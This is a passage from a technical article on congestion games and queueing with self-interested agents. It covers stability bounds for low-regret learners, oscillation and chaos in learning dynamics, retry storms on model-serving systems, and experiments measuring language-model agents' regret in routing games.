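Yao and colleagues also estimated how much weight an agent puts on the other's payoff, which plays the same role as w, in a second game where two agents choose how much to produce and more output lowers the price. Each agent produces 5 units in the selfish equilibrium, while 3.75 units each maximises their joint payoff. Both agents began at 5 units, which corresponds to a weight of 0, and reached 3.75, which corresponds to a weight of 1, by the fifth round. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce, the other's estimated weight dropped to 0, and it recovered after a conciliatory move. It fell to 0.6 near the end of the game and to 0 in the last round.

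This pattern looks more like self-interest over many rounds than altruism, with an agent holding back as long as that keeps the other cooperative. No single w describes it. Even using the full range from 0 to 1 would not make the bound apply, because agents that plan for later rounds need not be at an equilibrium of any one round.

Some evidence points to more stable tendencies. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and the division persisted across prompt variations. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that Claude stayed prosocial even under selfish framing, while GPT-4o followed instructions closely but was very sensitive to wording and language. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) has models write "Collective" and "Selfish" strategies and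 measures welfare for every mixture of the two. An operator can't assume that a value of w measured for one model and prompt holds for another.

To measure ρ, a tester could offer an agent a choice between a server with a fixed delay and a shared server, and raise the load on the shared one until the agent switches. In the two-server example, an agent that leaves B at 50 jobs instead of 100 has ρ = 2. If costs are steeper than affine, pessimism and altruism no longer have the same effect, so the tester would also have to vary the agent's own delay separately from the delay it causes others. The switching point would have to stay about the same when the prompt, the number of agents, the history of play and the number of remaining rounds change. For a mixed population in a finite game, the tester would need the highest and lowest values of ρ, because the known bound depends on those, not the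 average.

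## What if unfinished work carries over to the next round?

The guarantee for low-regret learners assumes that earlier rounds affect the current one only through what the agents learned from them. Commuting roughly fits this assumption. As Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) point out in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, Monday morning's traffic jam clears before Tuesday's begins.

Agents that share servers often carry unfinished work into the next round, because they resend calls that fail. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Python library, for example, retries a timed-out call twice by default. Failed calls in one round therefore add to the load in the next. Even if the agents' total cost stayed within 5/2 times the optimum for each round's load, the load could keep growing.

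### Agents that resend their jobs

Gaitonde and Tardos model this with agents that each keep a queue of unfinished jobs. Time runs in short steps:

1. Each agent receives a new job with a fixed probability, its arrival rate.
2. Each agent with unfinished jobs sends the oldest one to a server of its choice.
3. Each server takes the oldest job it has received and completes it with a fixed probability, its success rate.
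4. All other jobs return to their queues. Each agent learns only whether its own job succeeded.

The system is stable if the expected number of unfinished jobs stays below some fixed limit forever. With one agent and one server, the arrival rate must be below the success rate for this to happen. If both rates are 0.5, the expected backlog grows in proportion to the square root of time.

A central scheduler can keep a larger system stable if, for every k, the total success rate of the k fastest servers exceeds the total arrival rate of the k busiest agents. This must hold for every k, not just for the overall totals, because k agents sending one job each per step can use at most k servers at once.

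Gaitonde and Tardos proved that if a central scheduler could handle double the arrival rates, the system stays stable when each agent chooses servers for itself with low regret. An agent's regret is the number of extra jobs it would have completed by always using the best single server, if the backlogs and the other agents' choices had stayed the same. This regret must be low, with high probability, over every sufficiently long period.

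No factor below 2 is enough to guarantee that the backlog stays bounded. Suppose 100 agents each receive an average of 0.0101 jobs per step, one server always succeeds, and 99 others each succeed 0.99% of the time. If all the agents use the fast server, each completes a job in 1% of steps, slightly more than the 0.99% it would manage elsewhere, so none has regret. But 1.01 jobs arrive per step and only one is completed, so the backlog grows forever, even though the servers' total capacity is 1.96 times the arrival rate.

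### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Fu, Hu and Lin (2022), in *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases*, give a short version of the main step in the proof. They take a long period and call a job old if it arrived before some cutoff. They then consider an agent that still has old jobs at the end of the period, and any one server.

Whenever that server is able to complete a job, either it completes an old one or nobody has sent it an old one. In the second case, the agent's own old job would have had priority there and succeeded. An agent with low regret must have completed nearly as many jobs as it would have by always using this server. Therefore, apart from a small regret term,

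old jobs the server completed + old jobs the agent got completed ≥ jobs the server was able to complete.

We can pair each agent that still has old jobs with a different server and add up these inequalities. The left side counts each completed old job at most twice, once for its server and once for its agent, so at least half the capacity of the paired servers went to old jobs. If that half exceeds these agents' arrival rates, they work through their old jobs faster than new ones replace them. This holds for every cutoff date, so a large backlog tends to shrink.

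The proof depends on servers giving priority to older jobs. If servers instead pick at random among the jobs they receive, Gaitonde and Tardos show that the capacity required can grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of agents, so no constant factor is enough.

For example, suppose one busy agent receives an average of 0.11 jobs per step and 100 small agents receive 0.009 each. One server always succeeds, and 100 others succeed 3% of the time. Together, the servers can complete almost four times as many jobs as arrive. If everyone uses the fast server, the backlog grows, because 1.01 jobs arrive per step and that server completes at most one. But the small agents still succeed on more than 5% of their attempts, so they have no reason to leave. If older jobs had priority, the busy agent's backlog would keep being served first, the small agents' success rate would fall below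 3%, and they would move to the idle servers.

### Why short-sighted regret is the wrong goal

When unfinished work carries over, an agent's choice in one round affects its own later rounds, and ordinary regret ignores this effect. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example with two agents that each receive an average of 0.51 jobs per step. Server A always succeeds, and server B succeeds 49% of the time. If both agents always use A, each completes an average of 0.5 jobs per step. Switching to B would lower that to 0.49, so neither agent has regret, but their combined backlog grows by an average of 0.02 jobs per step.

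Suppose agent 1 instead makes one attempt in 20 at B. While both agents have jobs waiting, the servers complete 1 + 0.05 · 0.49 = 1.0245 jobs per step, more than the 1.02 that arrive, so the system is stable. Agent 1 also benefits, because each time it tries B, agent 2 completes a job at A, so agent 1 more often holds the older job and wins when it returns to A. Ordinary regret is calculated with the backlogs held fixed, so it leaves out this benefit and implies that agent 1 should never use B.

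Gaitonde and Tardos therefore also studied patient agents. Each agent uses the servers with fixed probabilities, which it chooses to minimise the long-run growth of its backlog. At every Nash equilibrium between these agents, the system is stable if a central scheduler could handle e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the arrivals. In the worst case, many agents each pick at random among an equal number of identical servers. About 37% of the servers then receive no job in any step, so only 63% of the capacity is in use, and 1/0.63 is about 1.58.

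This result covers only agents at an equilibrium, not agents that are still learning. In *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems*, Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet (2021) considered "policy regret", which compares an agent's record with what it would have achieved by following one fixed rule from the start, including the effect on the backlogs. They found cases where the system is unstable at factors just below 2 even though the agents have low policy regret. In their example, the agents rotate among the servers in step, but part of the time they move in pairs that collide. An agent that left the rotation would collide even more often.

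Sentenac and colleagues also designed a cooperative algorithm that is stable at any factor above 1. The agents do not communicate, but they use the same random numbers to avoid each other. Each must also know the number of agents and its own place in the order. Copies of one program could meet these conditions more easily than agents from unrelated companies.

### Servers that can hold one job

Real servers usually have some room for waiting jobs. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) models servers that can each hold one job. A server keeps attempting its job until it succeeds and rejects all others in the meantime. If several jobs reach an empty server together, it accepts one at random, regardless of their age. An agent counts a job as a success as soon as a server accepts it.

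Suppose one agent has an arrival rate of 1/2 and every server has a success rate of 1/3. Without buffers, no number of servers is enough, because the agent can try only one per step and succeeds a third of the time. Two servers are enough with buffers if the agent alternates between them. Each server then has two attempts at its job before the agent returns, so the probability that it is free by then is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which exceeds the arrival rate of 1/2.

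A low-regret learner may not find this pattern. If the agent picks one of the two servers at random each time, it sometimes returns to a server too early, and the servers accept only half its jobs. Regret compares this result with always using one server while holding the servers' states as they were. By that measure neither server would have done better, so the agent has no regret. But its jobs are accepted only as fast as they arrive, and the system is unstable. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026) proved in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* that random choice is the worst a no-regret learner can do with identical servers, and that strict rotation is the best possible policy.

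| Servers with success rate 1/3 | Jobs accepted per step, rotation | Jobs accepted per step, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The learner is therefore sure to be stable with three servers, one more than the agent needs if it alternates.

For many competing agents, Abel and colleagues proved that capacity equal to three times the arrivals is enough if every arrival rate is below 1/2, and that some systems need a factor of at least 2. Palma Foster and Tardos have since found the exact worst-case factor, 1/(1 − h), where h is the highest arrival rate of any agent. The factor is 2 when h is 1/2 and 1.11 when h is 0.1.

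Their argument looks at the least busy server. Let b be the share of steps in which it has a job, M the total capacity and L the total arrival rate. All servers are busy at least that often, so they complete at least bM jobs per step, and the total backlog grows by at most L − bM. In the remaining steps the least busy server would have accepted a job from anyone. An agent with a long queue and no regret therefore gets at least 1 − b jobs accepted per step, and the longest queue grows by at most h − (1 − b). Adding M times the longest queue to the total backlog gives a quantity whose growth per step is at most

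(L − bM) + M(h − 1 + b) = L − (1 − h)M.

The unknown b cancels, and the result is negative whenever capacity exceeds L/(1 − h).

Priority for older jobs is unnecessary here because an empty server always accepts a job, however slow the server is, so agents with a backlog have a reason to use idle slow servers. Without buffers, a slow server fails to process most of the jobs it receives, even when no other agent is using it.

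### Spare capacity instead of a ratio

These theorems give the amount of extra capacity that prevents selfish agents from making the backlog grow forever when a scheduler would not. They do not compare the agents' total cost with the optimum, because the ratio of average costs would also grow forever if the selfish agents' backlog did and the scheduler's did not. They resemble the earlier result of Roughgarden and Tardos, which compares selfish traffic with twice as much traffic routed optimally.

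A stable system can still have long waits. For one agent with an arrival rate of 0.5 and one server without a buffer, the average backlog is 2.5 jobs at a success rate of 0.6 but 25 jobs at 0.51. A learner's backlog may also rise sharply before the learner finds good servers, as happened in simulations by Palma Foster and Tardos.

Many systems need less capacity than the worst case requires. When Abel and colleagues simulated three learning agents and three servers, backlogs grew steadily only once arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity. But a single learner can come close to its worst case. Palma Foster and Tardos found that a standard learning algorithm using servers with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 got 0.606 jobs accepted per step. That is almost exactly the guaranteed minimum, and no policy could exceed 0.685.

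### Reading the result for agents that retry

Suppose an operator runs 50 agents that each make a new call every 20 seconds on average and can make one attempt per second. Each agent's arrival rate is 0.05 calls per second, so the total is 2.5. If the servers can each hold a waiting call, the total is multiplied by a factor of 1/0.95, so a capacity of about 2.7 calls per second is enough. If the servers can't hold calls but serve the oldest call first, the operator should plan for a capacity of at least 5 calls per second.

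This calculation assumes that failed attempts use no capacity, which is often false for language models. Zhang and Wang tested this on vLLM, a program that serves open models, using three models and one type of processor. Calls arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 2.7 times capacity. Clients gave up on an attempt after two minutes. Without retries, service recovered within about nine minutes of the surge, but when clients retried up to three times, none of the calls made in the 12 minutes after the surge got an answer.

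The server had kept working on attempts that the clients had abandoned. With four attempts per call, calls arriving at 60% of capacity produced a load of 240%. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes the same loop, known as a retry storm, in which retries keep a system overloaded after demand has fallen back below capacity.

Cancelling abandoned attempts did not restore service either, and only 13–38% of the later calls got an answer. On the model whose work Zhang and Wang traced, retries waited so long that they typically started less than half a second before their deadline. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts did restore service, but many calls made during the surge went unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same call also restored service, and every call from the surge onwards got an answer, though some were late.

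An operator would need to check several other assumptions:

- **Agents learn which servers work.** A client that retries on a fixed timer does not. In *ContinuityBench* (2026), 100 calls switched at once to a backup provider, which could have a limit as low as 15 requests a minute. Retrying at fixed intervals made them collide repeatedly, and the remedy was to randomise the waits.
- **Agents never drop a job.** Real clients give up after a few attempts. This keeps the backlog bounded, but a short queue may then hide many lost jobs, so the operator should count completed jobs as well.
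- **Arrival rates are steady.** The theorems concern long-run averages and do not say how quickly a system recovers from a surge. Without buffers, Fu and colleagues showed that the factor of 2 also covers a model in which an adversary controls the arrivals.
- **Each job needs only one server.** When jobs pass through several servers in turn, Fu and colleagues showed that no constant factor is enough if agents care only about the next step. Agents may favour a first server that accepts jobs quickly but passes them to a slow second one, where they pile up. The factor of 2 returns if servers favour the longest queues and an agent's reward for passing on a job is the length of its own queue minus that of the next.

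## Do learning agents settle where the bound applies?

The bounds for learners assume low regret. Agents can fail to achieve it if they react too strongly to a report on the servers or if the report is too old. Their choices may then swing back and forth forever, at a cost far above the equilibrium bound. They settle if they take small enough steps, but then they adapt slowly.

### Overshooting

Suppose 100 agents each send one job to server A or B in every round, and a server with x jobs takes x/50 seconds to finish each one. At an even split, every job takes 1 second, and the total of 100 seconds is the lowest possible. Now suppose the agents see a report of 60 jobs on A and 40 on B. If they all choose the server that looked faster, all 100 jobs land on B and take 2 seconds each. After the next report, they all switch to A. The total stays at 200 seconds per round as they keep switching,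 although an agent that stayed at one server would have waited about 1 second on average.

Most learning methods react less abruptly. In multiplicative weights, the standard method described earlier, each agent chooses A with some probability. After each round, it multiplies the ratio of its probability for A to its probability for B by e^(−η·d), where d is the number of seconds by which A was slower and η is the step size. If all agents start with a 60% probability for A, the number of jobs on A develops as follows:

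| Step size η | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 45 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 31 | 81 | 9 | 93 | 7 |

Near an even split, each round multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η, where η is the step size. A step size of 0.5 halves the imbalance, while a step size of 3 doubles it and moves it to the other server. Play settles if η is below 2. At η = 3, the number of jobs on A ends up alternating between 93 and 7, for a total of 174 seconds a round.

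An old report has the same effect as a large step. If the report changes only every six rounds and the agents react to it every round, six steps of size 0.5 add up to one step of size 3. Overshooting is also more likely when there are more jobs or when delays rise faster with load, because both increase the delay difference the agents react to. With N jobs, servers that take ax seconds when they have x jobs, a step size of η, and a new report every T rounds, play settles if η · T · a · N is below 4.

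### Choosing with old information

In *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, Fischer and Vöcking (2005) studied large populations whose agents do not all reconsider their paths at once. Each agent occasionally samples another path and may switch to it. Fischer and Vöcking asked which switching rules still lead to equilibrium when the information is old. They concluded that the difficulty of avoiding oscillation depends on the steepness of the delay functions and the maximum age of the information.

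In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher examined jobs that queue at one of many servers. A bulletin board shows the length of every queue but updates only every T seconds. When the board is out of date, sending each job to the shortest listed queue can work extremely badly. Picking two servers at random and using the one with the shorter listed queue works better over a wide range of conditions.

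To see why, suppose 90 jobs arrive per second at 100 servers that can each complete one job per second on average. When the board changes, it lists ten servers as empty. If every job goes to one of those ten, each receives nine jobs per second and has a queue of about 40 after five seconds. If each job instead goes to whichever of two random servers has the shorter listed queue, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two is listed as empty. Each of the ten then receives only 1.7 jobs per second, so its queue grows about a tenth as fast.

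Selfish agents may not follow this rule. Just after an update, an agent that reads the whole board can find an empty server, while the two-server rule usually gives it a longer queue. If every agent uses the whole board, the crowding returns. An operator may therefore have to enforce the rule, for example by showing each agent only two entries.

### From oscillation to chaos

In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) first studied a large population that uses multiplicative weights to choose between two routes, where the delay on each route is proportional to its load. Every equilibrium of this game is optimal, so its price of anarchy is 1. But they proved that for any fixed step size, however small, play becomes unstable once demand is high enough.

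Above that level, if the equilibrium divides the traffic equally, play alternates between two states, as in the example, and the average total cost approaches twice the optimum as demand grows. If the split is unequal, play eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues extended their results to more than two routes, polynomial costs, mixed populations and finite games with many agents.

The average load on each route still converges exactly to its equilibrium value. An operator who looks only at daily averages might therefore see an average of 50 jobs on each of two servers and miss that nearly all the jobs are on one server or the other at any moment.

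*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of chaos, restated here with 100 jobs treated as a divisible load. Server B always takes 2/3 of a second. Server A takes x/150 seconds when its load is x jobs, up to 70 jobs, and each job beyond 70 adds 0.05 seconds. After each round, the load on A falls by 100 jobs for every second A was slower than B, or rises at the same rate if A was faster.

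If A starts with 10 jobs, its load goes to 70, then 90, then back to 10, and the cycle repeats. If it starts with 11, its load goes to 70, 89, 15, 72, 83 and 38, so a difference of one job grows to 28 after six rounds. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a continuous rule with a three-round cycle has cycles of every length, and also uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into any cycle. This example uses gradient descent rather than multiplicative weights, so the problem is not limited to one algorithm.

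### Does this contradict the bound?

The loss is larger when delay rises more steeply with load. Piliouras and colleagues considered two identical servers whose delay is proportional to the load raised to a power p. In a large population, the even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. If the agents use multiplicative weights with a fixed step that is too large, almost every starting point leads to a two-round cycle. As the step grows, the average delay in this cycle approaches 2^p times the optimum. By comparison, the price of anarchy for large populations with polynomial delays of degree p grows only in proportion to p/ln p.

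| Degree p | Price of anarchy, large populations | Limit of the cycle's cost ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1,024 |

To find out whether this contradicts the guarantee for low-regret learners, we can calculate the agents' regret. Let σ be the share of jobs on the less busy server, and measure costs as a fraction of the delay when all the jobs are on one server. An agent's average cost is σ^(p+1) + (1 − σ)^(p+1). If it stayed at one server, it would find that server busy in half the rounds and pay (σ^p + (1 − σ)^p)/2. The difference is its regret per round:

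(1/2 − σ) · ((1 − σ)^p − σ^p).

This is positive whenever the split is uneven, and it stays the same in every round, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. As the swings approach their maximum, an agent could halve its cost by staying on either server. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the agents don't have the low regret that it assumes.

The version of the bound that includes regret still holds. At η = 3 in the first example, the average wait is 1.74 seconds, compared with 1 second for staying put, so the regret R is 74 seconds over the 100 jobs. The actual total wait is 174 seconds, which is below the bound of 4/3 · 100 + 4/3 · 74 = 232 seconds.

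Multiplicative weights is a low-regret method only if its step size is small compared with the range of possible costs. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent using it has low regret, and has to measure the regret at the step size in use.

Comparing the total delay with the bound would not always reveal the problem. For two identical servers with delays proportional to load, the worst assignment puts every job on one server, and its total delay is only twice the optimum. That is within the finite-game bound of 5/2, so every possible assignment in this game satisfies the bound.

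### The price of small steps

Agents can restore convergence by taking smaller steps, but how small the steps must be depends on the highest load the system might face. In the two-server example with 100 jobs, any step size η below 2 works. If demand might rise to 10,000 jobs, η must be below 0.02. At the usual 100 jobs, a step that small removes only about 2% of an imbalance per round, so halving the imbalance takes 34 rounds, whereas η = 1 would remove nearly all of it in one round.

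Steeper cost functions make the trade-off worse. At degree 4, doubling the number of jobs means dividing the step size by 16. Piliouras and colleagues point out that each agent would need to know the total number of agents and the degree of the cost function to choose the ideal step size. Using different step sizes does not solve the problem either, because mixed populations can also become chaotic, according to a 2025 result the paper cites.

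Multiplicative weights can also start with large steps and shrink them over time, which doesn't require knowing the demand. With the usual schedule, where the step falls as one over the square root of the number of rounds, oscillation eventually dies out. But for m routes with costs of degree p, the time this takes grows at least as fast as m^(2p). At degree 4, doubling the number of routes multiplies this lower bound by 256. Chotibut and colleagues also showed that if the population grows slowly as the steps shrink, play can remain chaotic forever.

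Agents can also take turns reacting. If a random tenth of them react to each report, the average reaction is a tenth as large, so play near an even split stays stable for steps up to ten times larger. But at any given step size, the whole system adapts more slowly, and the largest safe step still shrinks as demand grows.

### Worst cases that learners avoid

Learning can also lead to better outcomes than the bound guarantees. At the bad equilibrium of the three-agent game with a ratio of 5/2, every agent uses its triple of resources and has a cost of 5, which would stay the same if it alone switched to its pair. Suppose instead that two of the agents each have a 10% chance of choosing their pairs. The third agent's triple then costs 5.1 on average and its pair 4.7. The pair is better unless both of the other agents are certain to choose their triples.

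In this game, Rosenthal's sum, which falls whenever an agent switches to its own advantage, is 12, its maximum, when all the agents choose triples and 6 when all choose pairs. Piliouras and colleagues proved that whenever all three agents start by randomising, learning in small continuous steps that lower this sum moves them away from the bad equilibrium. In a four-agent network that also reaches 5/2, agents may spend a long time near the bad equilibrium before moving to the optimum.

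These results concern games built to reach the bound exactly. A small change to the costs can turn the bad outcome into an equilibrium that attracts learners, although only from a small set of starting points. Learning does not remove the 4/3 ratio for large populations. In the original two-server example, learners that take small steps end up on the shared server, and the total approaches 100 seconds instead of the optimal 75.

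Hill, Collins and Brown measured how firmly agents prefer their equilibrium choices. Their "stability margin" S is the total extra cost the agents would face if each switched alone to its part of the optimum, divided by the total equilibrium cost. They proved that in any congestion game that reaches the worst-case ratio for its class, S is zero, even if a designer has added tolls that depend only on each resource's own cost function. (The earlier result covered games with payoffs.)

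The smoothness argument gives a better guarantee without tolls. The costs after switching now sum to (1 + S) times the equilibrium cost, so the bound for finite affine games becomes 5/(2 + 3S).

| Stability margin S | Bound, finite affine games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 |

If agents would lose an average of 20% by switching, their equilibrium costs less than twice the optimum. Hill and colleagues can tighten bounds of this kind for some sizes of loss by solving an optimisation problem. Their method also handles tolls. The problem has about 4^n variables for n agents, or about a million for ten agents, so it is practical only for small groups.

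### Low regret with obviously bad choices

Low regret limits the total cost, but agents with low regret can still make choices that don't make sense. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with two agents and two servers, where a server with x jobs takes x seconds. Each agent can also add a useless step to its job that always takes, say, 0.4 seconds. Adding the step is a dominated choice, meaning that another choice is better whatever the other agent does.

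Suppose the agents always use different servers, swap servers at random and always include the useless step. Each job takes 1.4 seconds. If an agent had stayed at one server and left out the step, it would have shared that server with the other agent half the time and averaged 1.5 seconds. Neither agent has any regret, so their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both waste 0.4 seconds each round. The total is 1.4 times the optimum, well within the bound.

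Some learning algorithms converge to this pattern, and their regret falls as fast as theory allows. But Piliouras and colleagues designed those algorithms to produce it, so the result does not show that ordinary learners waste time this way. Swap regret, a stricter test, would detect the waste. It measures how much time an agent would have saved by replacing one choice with another every time it made it, which here is 0.4 seconds a round. But low swap regret does not guarantee stable play. The paper constructs a game with six agents and two choices each where swap regret vanishes at the best possible rate while play remains chaotic from some starting points.

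### When a fitted cost curve breaks the bound

The bound of 5/2 requires costs of the form ax + b, where x is the load and neither a nor b is negative. Real costs can have a negative b even if they are always positive and rise with load. Piliouras and colleagues describe a machine that takes 1 second with one user and 3 seconds with two, which gives the formula 2x − 1. A regression on server logs can easily produce such a formula, because the logs contain no data for a load of zero.

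The proof fails where it adds the fixed delays, because it assumes that b·y ≤ 5/3 · b·y, which is false when b is negative. For the cost 2x − 1, we can repair the proof with λ = 2.6 and μ = 0.4, which gives a bound of about 4.3. But no single bound covers all affine costs with negative b.

For example, suppose a server takes 99x − 98 milliseconds per job when it has x jobs, so one job takes 1 millisecond and two take 100 each. Two agents each choose between two such servers. If both pick at random, neither can gain by changing, and their total time averages 101 milliseconds. The optimum is 2 milliseconds, so the ratio is about 50, and steeper costs can make it arbitrarily large.

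Learners would almost never stay at this random equilibrium, since any slight preference for different servers grows until they separate. But in other games the bad equilibrium attracts them. Piliouras and colleagues construct a game with two agents and two choices each in which about 26% of starting points lead to the worse of two stable equilibria. They then subtract the same constant from every outcome's cost so that the better equilibrium's cost is close to zero. As that cost approaches zero, the average ratio grows without limit.

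The subtraction changes the ratio, because the same absolute loss is now divided by a smaller optimum, but it does not change what any agent wants to do or how it learns. When the fitted costs have a negative intercept, reporting the loss in seconds or dollars may be more informative.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated commuters who learn which route to take. Each agent keeps an estimate of the value of each route, usually takes the route that looks best and occasionally tries a random one. Agents start from two places, and their learning speed may depend on where they start. The paper's "price of learning" is the expected total cost at a given moment divided by the optimal total cost, whether or not the agents are at equilibrium.

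One network is a version of Braess's paradox, and the other is a simplified Amsterdam metro before and after two expansions. Before simulating any learning, the researchers calculated the equilibria with 100 agents at each starting point:

| Network | Total cost, equilibrium | Total cost, optimum | Gap in average cost between starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess, without the extra link | 300 | 300 | 0 |
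| Braess, with the extra link | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Metro, before the North–South line | 9,700 | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| Metro, with the North–South line | 7,349 | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| Metro, with a further West–Amstel link | 6,648 | 6,648 | 4.52 |

The metro's equilibrium is optimal at every stage, so any price of learning above 1 there comes from the learning. In equilibrium, each expansion also appears to make the metro fairer. In the simulations, however, Michailidis and colleagues found that expansions could increase both efficiency and inequality, especially when fast learners took advantage of new routes before the others adapted. A bound on total cost would not reveal the increase in inequality, because it does not depend on who bears the cost.

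*Fighting for Routes* (2023) studies route planners that each control a fixed share of the traffic and try to minimise the total travel time of their own vehicles, as competing taxi companies might. The original two-server example, with a constant server A and a shared server B, illustrates how the number of planners affects the total time. With one planner for all 100 jobs, the total is the optimal 75 seconds. With two planners controlling 50 jobs each, it is 77.8 seconds, because each planner considers the delay it causes its own jobs but not the other's. With ten equal planners it is 91.7 seconds, and with very many it approaches the selfish total of 100.

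The study trained planners with an actor–critic method, in which one part of the program chooses routes and another learns to estimate how good those choices are. The trained planners chose inefficient routes, as the theory predicts, and the loss came from their separate goals. In this case, learning led to the kind of outcome the price of anarchy describes.

The total also depends on how traffic is divided among planners. In the two-server example, it is only 75.3 seconds if one of two planners controls 90 of the jobs. But *Fighting for Routes* proves that when vehicles can choose their own planner, the resulting equilibrium has the highest total cost.

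## Do language-model agents choose well enough for the bound?

An analyst can only tell whether a language-model agent has low regret by measuring it, because the model has no step size to check. In small repeated games, language models often do as well as standard learning algorithms. But some larger groups sharing a resource have stayed for dozens of rounds in an outcome where almost any agent could have cut its cost by more than two-thirds just by moving.

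### Tests of regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test, which used GPT-4 and several other models of the time. In each round, the model chose a probability for each option and then learned the loss for every option. Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a trend or a cycle. The models also played six well-known types of game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round fell. The models' regret was often lower than that of two standard low-regret algorithms.

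Average regret per round can be falling and still be far from zero, and the bound depends on how much remains. Over 500 rounds of random costs, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85, compared with 0.6 for one of the standard algorithms. If these rates continued, ten times as many rounds would reduce average regret by 29% for GPT-4o and by 60% for the algorithm.

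Park and colleagues also designed sequences on which GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed. In one, the option with the lower loss alternated every round, with some noise in the losses. In another, the environment assigned a loss of 10 to whichever option the model favoured and zero to the other. A model that puts all its probability on one option each round loses 10 every time, although choosing the better option throughout would have averaged a loss of 5 or less. To avoid regret, the model has to keep its probabilities close to even. In both cases, the researchers could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The second sequence resembles what happens when many agents reason alike, because the server they all favour becomes crowded.

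The way a prompt presents past rounds also affects how well agents choose. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each agent on a route with n agents bears a cost of 210 + 10n, so an even split is optimal and gives each agent a cost of 300. When agents saw a full transcript of earlier rounds, only about 15% of them were on the quieter route in a typical round. A steady 15:85 split would give an average cost of 344. When agents saw a summary table instead, about 40% were on the quieter route, and average regret was four to five times lower. The best version used a summary that showed agents their regret instead of their payoff and left out what others had chosen, and it did about as well as two standard low-regret algorithms.

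Goodyear and colleagues then added a link that produces Braess's paradox and raises the equilibrium cost from 300 to 360. Summaries again brought the agents closer to equilibrium, which generally left them worse off. Reducing regret therefore does not always reduce the total cost, even though low regret limits how high that cost can get.

Summarising the history does not always help, either. In one of Park and colleagues' sequences, the better option alternated for a while and then stayed the same, and GPT-4 had much higher regret with summarised history than with the raw record. An operator would have to test a prompt format on its own task.

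Training can reduce regret, but it may introduce other problems. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on tasks where they saw only the result of their own choice. The models' regret fell to about the level of standard algorithms, but they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and fail badly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on games with two or three options per player. On games with five to seven options, the share of answers close to equilibrium rose from 2% to 61%. Putting solved examples in the prompt instead lowered success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%.

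Park and colleagues proposed training models to minimise regret. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that such training can end with a single-layer model using a known learning method. This is encouraging, but real language models have many layers, so the result doesn't guarantee that they would do the same.

### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested larger populations in a simple congestion game. Each day, 50 agents choose between two identical roads. A road that carries a share *s* of the agents takes 20 + 80*s* minutes, so it takes about 20 minutes when nearly empty, 60 when the agents split evenly and 100 when everyone uses it.

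Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning turned off. The prompt explained the rules, listed the agent's own roads and travel times over the previous five days, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react. It also included one of four traffic broadcasts:

- no report
- the previous day's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the less crowded road
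- the same tip with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the road might become congested

The researchers ran each version ten times for 60 rounds, with random choices in the first round. The regret column below is calculated from their cost formula.

| Broadcast | Average minutes | Ratio to optimum | Agents changing road each day | Average regret, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
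| None | 96.4 | 1.61 | 99% | about 36 |
| Travel times | 71.5 | 1.19 | 66% | at least 11 |
| Tip | 64.4 | 1.07 | 71% | at least 4 |
| Tip and warning | 94.8 | 1.58 | 7% | about 70 |

Without a report, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on one road and left the other almost empty, because they expected everyone else to switch to it. In one warned run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. All ten warned populations were still stuck in runs extended to 100 rounds.

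The game is not hard. A simple learning program that favoured whichever road had been faster in its own experience averaged 61 minutes without any report. When it also received a report of both roads' travel times, it overreacted and averaged 91 minutes, but the same report improved the GPT agents' result.

### What the bound says about these runs

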